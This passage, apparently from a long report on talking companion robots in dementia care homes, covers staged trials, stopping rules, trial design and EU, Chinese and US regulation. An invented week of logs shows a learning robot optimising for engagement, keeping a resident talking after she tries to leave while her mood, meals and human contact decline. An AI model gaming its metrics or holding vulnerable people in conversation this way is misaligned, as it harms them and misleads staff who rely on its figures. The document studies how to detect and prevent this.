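The Sparrows expected economic pressure to lead care homes to use robots in place of people, and the Sharkeys warned of "a factory for the elderly". The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh holds that good care should always include significant human contact.

Mihailov and Wangmo reply that these arguments are objections to neglect, and that losing some contact does no harm as long as a person still has enough. They also think robots are unlikely to replace carers on a large scale, because care involves many connected tasks that no machine can take over as a whole. They cite research in Japan, where robots increased the need for staff. They also cite a study by Wada and Shibata in which, after a robot arrived, residents talked more to each other and quiet residents talked more to family and nurses.

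Their point about having enough company is sound, but many care-home residents may already have too little, and for them any reduction matters. A robot can also reduce human contact without replacing a carer, if it takes over the twenty minutes that the carer used to spend with a resident and a photograph album. Some of the extra work in Japan went into making sure that the machines functioned, rather than into time with residents. Wada and Shibata studied the robotic seal PARO, which people can pass around and talk about together. A robot that asks one person about her own life may not bring a group together in the same way.

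In the interviews in India, one participant with dementia thought that a robot would help him connect with his grandchildren. A carer wanted one because the man she looked after was always lonely and she was always busy. The robot might give him extra company if she really has no time to spare, but it might replace her company if she would otherwise have sat with him.

The outcome depends largely on how the home uses the time the robot frees, which the manager may know before the robot arrives. If the home plans to cancel the Tuesday reminiscence group, whoever asks the woman for her consent should tell her, because the cancellation is a foreseeable consequence of saying yes.

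## Trying out and supervising the robot in a care home

Talking robots are already used in care homes in Australia and Germany and in private homes in the United States. Their makers publish a lot about what the robots can do but very little about what, if anything, the software learns to maximise. A care home that introduces one has to find out for itself how the robot behaves with residents, by trying it out in steps small enough that a mistake does little harm.

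### The robots in use

ElliQ looks like a desk lamp with a tablet beside it. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics sells it in the United States to people over 60 who spend most of their time alone. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it was greeting its owners there in August 2026. According to the ElliQ website, the company did not design it for people with severe cognitive impairment, so many care-home residents are ruled out. After asking a question, ElliQ listens for a few seconds and then turns its microphones off, which could cut off people who are slow to start an answer.

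Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) write in *Building a companion* that ElliQ learns from interactions what a person wants or would rather not do, and adapts its suggestions to fit. Two of the paper's seven authors work for Intuition Robotics. The company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, told Wessling (2025), in *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ’s core strength, says Intuition Robotics*, that the robot starts about 60% of interactions. Whether it speaks or only turns on a light depends on a confidence score. Oitzman and Demaitre (2026) report in *Negotiating independence* that Skuler later put its contacts with each user at 45 a day. If both figures held, the robot would start about 27 conversations a day, or about one every half hour that the person is awake.

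Under Intuition Robotics' *AI Code of Ethics*, the robot should serve the user's wellbeing and limit how often it initiates contact each day, but the code doesn't specify a limit. Berlinger and colleagues recommend limiting the time people spend with companion robots, and interpret the code as rejecting metrics that favor talking with a machine over talking with people. These stated aims are better than increasing the number of words per session. Neither document discloses a reward or training objective, so an outsider can't tell whether the software follows these aims.

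Navel is a 72-centimetre-tall social robot from Munich. Its maker says 100 were in daily use in care homes by March 2026, according to heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use*. Worldcrunch describes software that estimates emotions from residents' faces and keeps a profile of each person's hobbies, wishes and worries. The founder, Claude Toussaint, said that residents' data isn't used to train AI. The care provider Evangelische Heimstiftung, which piloted the robot, calls it "constantly learning" but doesn't explain how. The robot could be remembering that a resident likes puzzles, or learning which questions keep him talking.

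Abi is a brightly coloured humanoid robot, about four feet tall, made by Andromeda Robotics. mecwacare's *Australia’s largest rollout of humanoid companion robots transforms aged care* (2026) announced 22 of them for more than 1,500 residents, about 68 per robot. In Pulse 2.0's *Andromeda Robotics*, the chief executive, Grace Brown, said that Abi processes facial expressions and tone of voice and builds an evolving model of each resident, but she gave no training objective. The Optimal Ageing Centre's *Natural Interaction Strategies for Long-Term Robot Use for Elderly Care* describes a doctoral project with the company that is developing algorithms to respond to changes in a resident's engagement. It doesn't state whether engagement would be the reward, or whether any of this work runs on the robots now in care homes.

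Less information is available about other robots. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra, 2026) cites a study in which loneliness and depression fell after people had used Hyodol, a South Korean talking doll, for a long time, but it doesn't describe how the doll chooses what to say. CBS News' *Bay Area adult day care center uses AI-powered robot to entertain clients* shows Mirokai, which can cost $80,000, leading trivia games for people who mostly have mild to moderate dementia. Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?* describes a small robot called Wukong listening to a resident's story at a nursing home in Shenzhen and summing up her feelings. A vice president of the home thinks its robots have improved through training in real settings, but the article doesn't identify what the training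 rewarded.

A more practical robot comes from the University of New Hampshire. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) reports that the project had moved from the laboratory into homes by November 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026) describes the robot prompting Brian Marquis, who has dementia, to exercise, eat lunch and drink water, and asking him to answer yes or no.

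A care home should ask the robot's maker, in writing, whether residents' reactions change the robot's later choices, what score drives those changes, and whether the home can turn them off. If the maker won't answer, the home can still test the robot's behaviour, but it should assume that an update could change that behaviour without notice.

### A staged introduction

The thresholds below are suggestions, and a home with frailer residents may want stricter ones. At every stage, a refusal ends the session. The stopping rules in the table apply to the whole stage. When one is met, the robot goes back to the previous stage until somebody has found the cause.

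| Stage | Entry condition | Person responsible | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on recordings | The people recorded have agreed, and the robot has passed the gaming tests | The technical lead, with a dementia nurse who judges the suggestions | One dangerous or coercive suggestion, or more than three poor ones in 300 |
| Staff approve each suggestion | 300 replayed turns within those limits | A carer who knows the resident | One suggestion that ignores a refusal, or more than one rejection in 20 |
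| Short attended sessions | Ten approved sessions with that resident, with at most one rejection in 100 | The attending carer, who reports to the nurse in charge | The robot keeps talking after a refusal, or distress outlasts the session by ten minutes |
| Limited independent use | Twenty attended sessions with no failed stop and no drop in her usual mood afterwards | The nurse in charge, named on the rota for that shift | Any of the above, an alert that nobody answers, or lower mood two days running |

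In a replay, the robot receives a recording of a real conversation and suggests a reply at each turn. The nurse judges those suggestions, but she can't tell how the resident would have answered them. Even if she finds nothing wrong in 300 turns, the true rate of bad suggestions could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate about 40% of 50-turn sessions would contain at least one bad suggestion.

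In the next stage, a carer catches those before the resident hears them. Each sentence the robot proposes appears on the carer's tablet, and the carer approves, changes or rejects it. People who approve nearly everything soon stop reading closely, so the home should first test its carers on a replay with ten bad suggestions mixed in. A carer who lets three of them through isn't ready to supervise. Carers also need a button for "say nothing", which is not among the reminiscence robot's actions. Approving every sentence takes as much staff time as talking to the resident, so no home will do it for long.

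In attended sessions, the robot speaks by itself for about ten minutes while a carer sits within reach of the stop button. The study in India by Lima and colleagues is a good model for the first few sessions. A researcher ran each session while a psychologist watched the person and scored attention, attitude, difficulty and disruptions. Two people should attend at first, because one carer can't easily keep a conversation on track and score it too.

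Worldcrunch describes a session that shows why the second person is needed. At a German home for people with disabilities, a resident called Klaus was working on a 3,000-piece puzzle, and Navel asked him one question after another about it. He answered a few, but he wanted the attention of the supervisor, Fabian, who eventually switched Navel off. A log of the conversation would have contained several relevant answers about puzzles, which could be mistaken for interest in talking to the robot. Navel also can't listen while it is speaking, so a resident who says "stop" mid-sentence needs a button or another person to interrupt it.

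Independent use should start with one resident at a time, for 15 minutes, in daylight and within sight of staff. Someone should look in after five minutes and again an hour after the session ends. Even if no stop fails in twenty attended sessions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, which is one reason to keep these limits for months.

Care homes should leave evening use until last, and allow it only if a named person can reach the room within a minute or two. UC Davis Health's *UC Davis launches first long-term U.S. study led by nurses* (2026) points out that fewer staff work in the evening, when emotional needs are greater. Managers will be tempted to use the robot then because it could help most, but there may be nobody free to notice that it is upsetting someone.

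### Should it go on learning?

The word "learning" covers changes with very different risks. A robot can store a new fact about a resident, slow down its speech for her, or change which remark it chooses when she seems confused. Staff can read and correct a stored fact, and they can hear whether the speech is too fast, but they may not notice a change in the choice of remarks for weeks.

With a fixed policy, residents get the same robot that passed the attended sessions. Its logs from March and June are also comparable, so if a woman talks less in June, a change in the robot's policy isn't the reason. The drawback is that as her dementia progresses, questions that suited her in March may be too hard by the autumn. A fixed policy won't adjust unless it already includes easier questions for the states she is in by then, or a carer changes the settings.

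Continued learning could in principle help the robot adapt as a resident declines, but a home would struggle to tell whether each new version was safe. Suppose that 5% of sessions normally leave someone upset, and a new version doubles this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the home would need about 435 sessions with each version, and more if they all came from the same few residents. Ten residents with one session a day would take about six weeks to complete 435 sessions. If the policy changed weekly, it would have changed six times before anyone could judge the first version.

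A reasonable compromise is to let the program learn from the logs on a separate computer, while the robot in the lounge keeps its policy for at least three months. A carer then reviews the proposed changes, and the new version goes back to the approval stage. Updates to a robot whose policy never learns need some of this checking too. After one software update, care staff complained that Navel's head wobbled and that it announced bingo for "ten colon zero zero". Staff would find it harder to notice if an update made the robot more likely to ask one more question after a goodbye.

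### A trial that could detect harm

Staff impressions can't show whether a robot does harm. In Andromeda's own survey, 74% of staff said they had seen less agitation with Abi, but the survey had no comparison group and the staff knew who had used the robot. The year-long study at a home near Sacramento will observe up to 25 residents with Abi without changing their care. This is a good way to discover problems nobody predicted and to see what happens once the novelty fades. But without a comparison group, the study can't separate the robot's effects from the changes dementia causes over a year.

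A more convincing trial would randomly assign residents to the robot, a human visitor or usual care. Sessions with the robot and the visitor would last the same number of minutes, take place at the same times of day and use the same photographs. If residents do worse with the robot than with a visitor but better than with usual care, a home should recruit volunteer visitors if it can, but may still want the robot if it can't find any.

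The people who judge the outcomes shouldn't know whether a resident spent time with the robot or the visitor. Anyone in the room during a session would know, so a trained observer could come an hour later, when both have gone, and spend ten minutes rating each resident's mood. Residents will sometimes reveal which they had by mentioning the robot, and the observer should record when that happens. To rate the sessions themselves, raters could watch silent film of the resident's face, with the robot or visitor out of shot. Longer-term wellbeing scales would show whether any change lasted.

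The trial should count refusals from the moment someone offers a session. Suppose that residents accept 90 of 100 visits and 9 of those leave them upset, while they accept 70 of 100 robot sessions and 7 leave them upset. In both cases, 10% of the accepted sessions left residents upset, but residents refused the robot three times as often. The trial should also count distress during the session, in the hour after it and that evening, and researchers should observe every group equally closely. If a researcher watches only the robot sessions, they will find more distress there because they are looking harder.

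A small trial that finds no difference could easily have missed a moderate harm. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error on a wellbeing scale is about half a standard deviation either way. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100 people per group, or about 300 to detect it separately in mild, moderate and severe dementia. Few trials will be that large, but researchers should still report the result and margin of error for each stage, because a benefit for people with mild dementia could hide harm to those who can't easily leave a conversation with the robot.

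If residents of the same home were split between the two groups, the comparison group would also meet the robot in the corridor. Assigning whole homes to a group avoids this but requires more people, because residents of the same home tend to have similar results. With 20 residents per home and a typical correlation of 0.05 between their results, the number needed nearly doubles, to about 195 per group. The 22 Australian homes could have supplied that many. Half of them, chosen at random, could have had the robot first while the other half had visitors. Giving 20 residents three 15-minute visits a week would have taken 15 hours a week in each home.

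A trial should also measure how people interact with each other, because a count of words spoken to the robot would miss it if the robot got a quiet man talking to his neighbour. *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore*, in The Straits Times, reports that a study of about 70 older people at four centres is testing whether two small robots, Lovot and Kebbi, help quiet people open up to others in a group.

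### One week in the logs

The following invented figures describe a woman in her first week of independent use with a robot that is still learning and has no time limit. In the two weeks before the robot arrived, her usual mood score was 4 out of 5.

| Day | Minutes with robot | Words she spoke to it | Turns the robot flagged as upset | Robot's remarks after she first tried to leave | Mood an hour later | Supper eaten | Minutes talking with people |
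|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | 310 | 2 | 0 | 4 | All | 40 |
| Tuesday | 14 | 365 | 2 | 1 | 4 | All | 35 |
| Wednesday | 17 | 450 | 2 | 2 | 4 | All | 30 |
| Thursday | 21 | 570 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Three-quarters | 20 |
| Friday | 24 | 640 | 1 | 7 | 3 | Half | 15 |
| Saturday | 28 | 760 | 1 | 10 | 2 | Half | 10 |
| Sunday | 31 | 845 | 0 | 12 | 2 | A quarter | 10 |

She spoke 173% more words on Sunday than on Monday because she stayed longer. Her rate of speech barely changed, from about 26 words a minute to 27. The probable reason she stayed is in the fifth column. At one remark every 20 seconds, the 12 remarks on Sunday kept her there for about four minutes after she first tried to go. A manager who saw only the robot's own figures would miss this and be pleased that she was saying more and that the robot no longer detected any upset.

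The last three columns show that she is doing worse. Her mood falls by two points, she leaves most of her supper, and she spends 10 minutes talking with people instead of 40. None of these figures comes from the robot, whose own count of upset turns improves all week even as she gets worse.

An infection can make someone with dementia withdrawn and put her off her food within days, so after one bad week a nurse should examine her before anyone blames the robot. But if the records show that the robot kept talking after she said goodbye, an infection wouldn't explain that, and it would be a fault in the robot even if she were doing well.

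Under the stopping rules above, the robot would have gone back to attended sessions on Tuesday, after one remark. If nobody had noticed that remark, the rule about mood would have applied on Friday. No rule based on words would have stopped the robot.

A carer can record a resident's mood, supper and company in a couple of minutes, but counting the remarks made after she tries to leave means listening to part of the recording. Care staff using Navel can see which residents the robot holds data on but can't read what those residents said, which Worldcrunch attributes to European privacy law. A home can protect that privacy and still check the robot if the resident agrees to let one named reviewer hear the last few minutes of each session. If she doesn't agree, a carer should be in the room when sessions end.

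### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability and distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025. It covers effects as well as aims, so if a robot learned to stop people leaving, its maker couldn't defend it by saying that nobody intended this. Dementia would clearly count as a vulnerability, but it's uncertain what would count as significant harm. Months of missed meals and lost visits might, but four more minutes of talk probably wouldn't.

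The same article bans inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Worldcrunch reports that the ban covers Navel because a care home is a workplace. Toussaint said he had been told that the robot would be added to a list of exceptions. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, however, the ban protects staff and job applicants but not customers. On that reading, a robot may estimate a resident's mood, but a camera in the lounge must not estimate the mood of a care assistant walking past. The guidelines don't bind courts, so the home should get legal advice.

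The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a robot that judges mood only from the words in a transcript would probably fall outside the definition. It is also unclear whether confusion counts as an emotion under the Act. The preamble lists emotions such as sadness and anger and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, but confusion belongs to neither group.

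The Act classes the emotion recognition it permits as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The earlier date applies to emotion recognition and the later one to AI in products such as medical devices. The bans remain in force during the delay.

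Under the Act, makers must also design such a robot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and homes must tell people when a system is inferring their emotions. A notice at the door might be enough for a visitor, but a resident who forgets it within minutes needs to be told again.

### China and the American states

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. They cover services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally, and a robot that listens to a resident's story and comforts her seems to fit that description. It is less clear how the rules apply when the customer is a nursing home rather than the resident.

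In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules under which providers would have to help older people name an emergency contact, and alert that contact if the person's life, health or property were in danger. Providers could not imitate an older person's relatives, so a robot could not speak as a resident's late husband. They also could not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and would have to give users an easy way to exit. A home should check the final wording of each provision before relying on it.

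Under the draft, a 200-point penalty for leaving would have been hard to defend. The draft also called for providers to assess users' emotions and dependence. European law restricts such assessments, so a maker that sells in both places may need different software for each.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A reminiscence robot with stored profiles probably does all of this, but one that starts fresh each day may not be covered. The operator must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm, and must tell the user that they aren't talking to a human at the start and at least every three hours. In a half-hour session, one sentence at the start would meet this disclosure requirement, even if a resident forgot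 it immediately.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that the system isn't human only if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. Few people would mistake a lamp or a yellow robot for a human, but the law contains no guidance on how to apply that test to a woman with dementia who does. The law also requires a procedure for suicidal talk. If a widow says that she wants to be with her late husband, the robot should alert staff, since a crisis line number may be no use to her.

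An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive engagement, but legislators removed that part before the bill passed. The law regulates what a companion must disclose and how it handles a crisis, but doesn't address rewarding a companion for keeping an adult talking. In both states, it is unclear whether the "operator" is the maker, the care home or both, so a contract should settle who does what.

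### When the robot is a medical device

In both Europe and the United States, whether a robot counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker claims for it. A robot sold for company and conversation about photographs probably isn't one, but the same robot probably is if its maker sells it to treat depression in dementia or to detect cognitive decline. PARO's maker sells the robotic seal as a medical device in both places.

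Monitoring is the feature most likely to make a talking robot a medical device. According to Oitzman and Demaitre, ElliQ can watch for changes in sleep, mood and activity, alert clinicians, assess the risk of falls and use ordinary conversation to score a person's independence. The company stresses that ElliQ doesn't diagnose, but regulators would look at how clinicians are meant to use the results, and a score that guides treatment needs more evidence than a reminder to drink water. If the reminiscence robot used its confusion flags only to choose its questions, they would raise few medical issues. Sending the doctor a weekly chart of those flags could turn the same software into a diagnostic aid, and nobody has measured its error rate for that resident.

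Regulating the robot as a medical device would also limit how it could learn. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorize specified changes to a device's software in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. This arrangement could suit a fixed policy with reviewed updates, but it would be much harder to apply to a policy that changes after every conversation, because the maker would have to show beforehand that whatever the robot learned from a particular resident would stay within safe limits.
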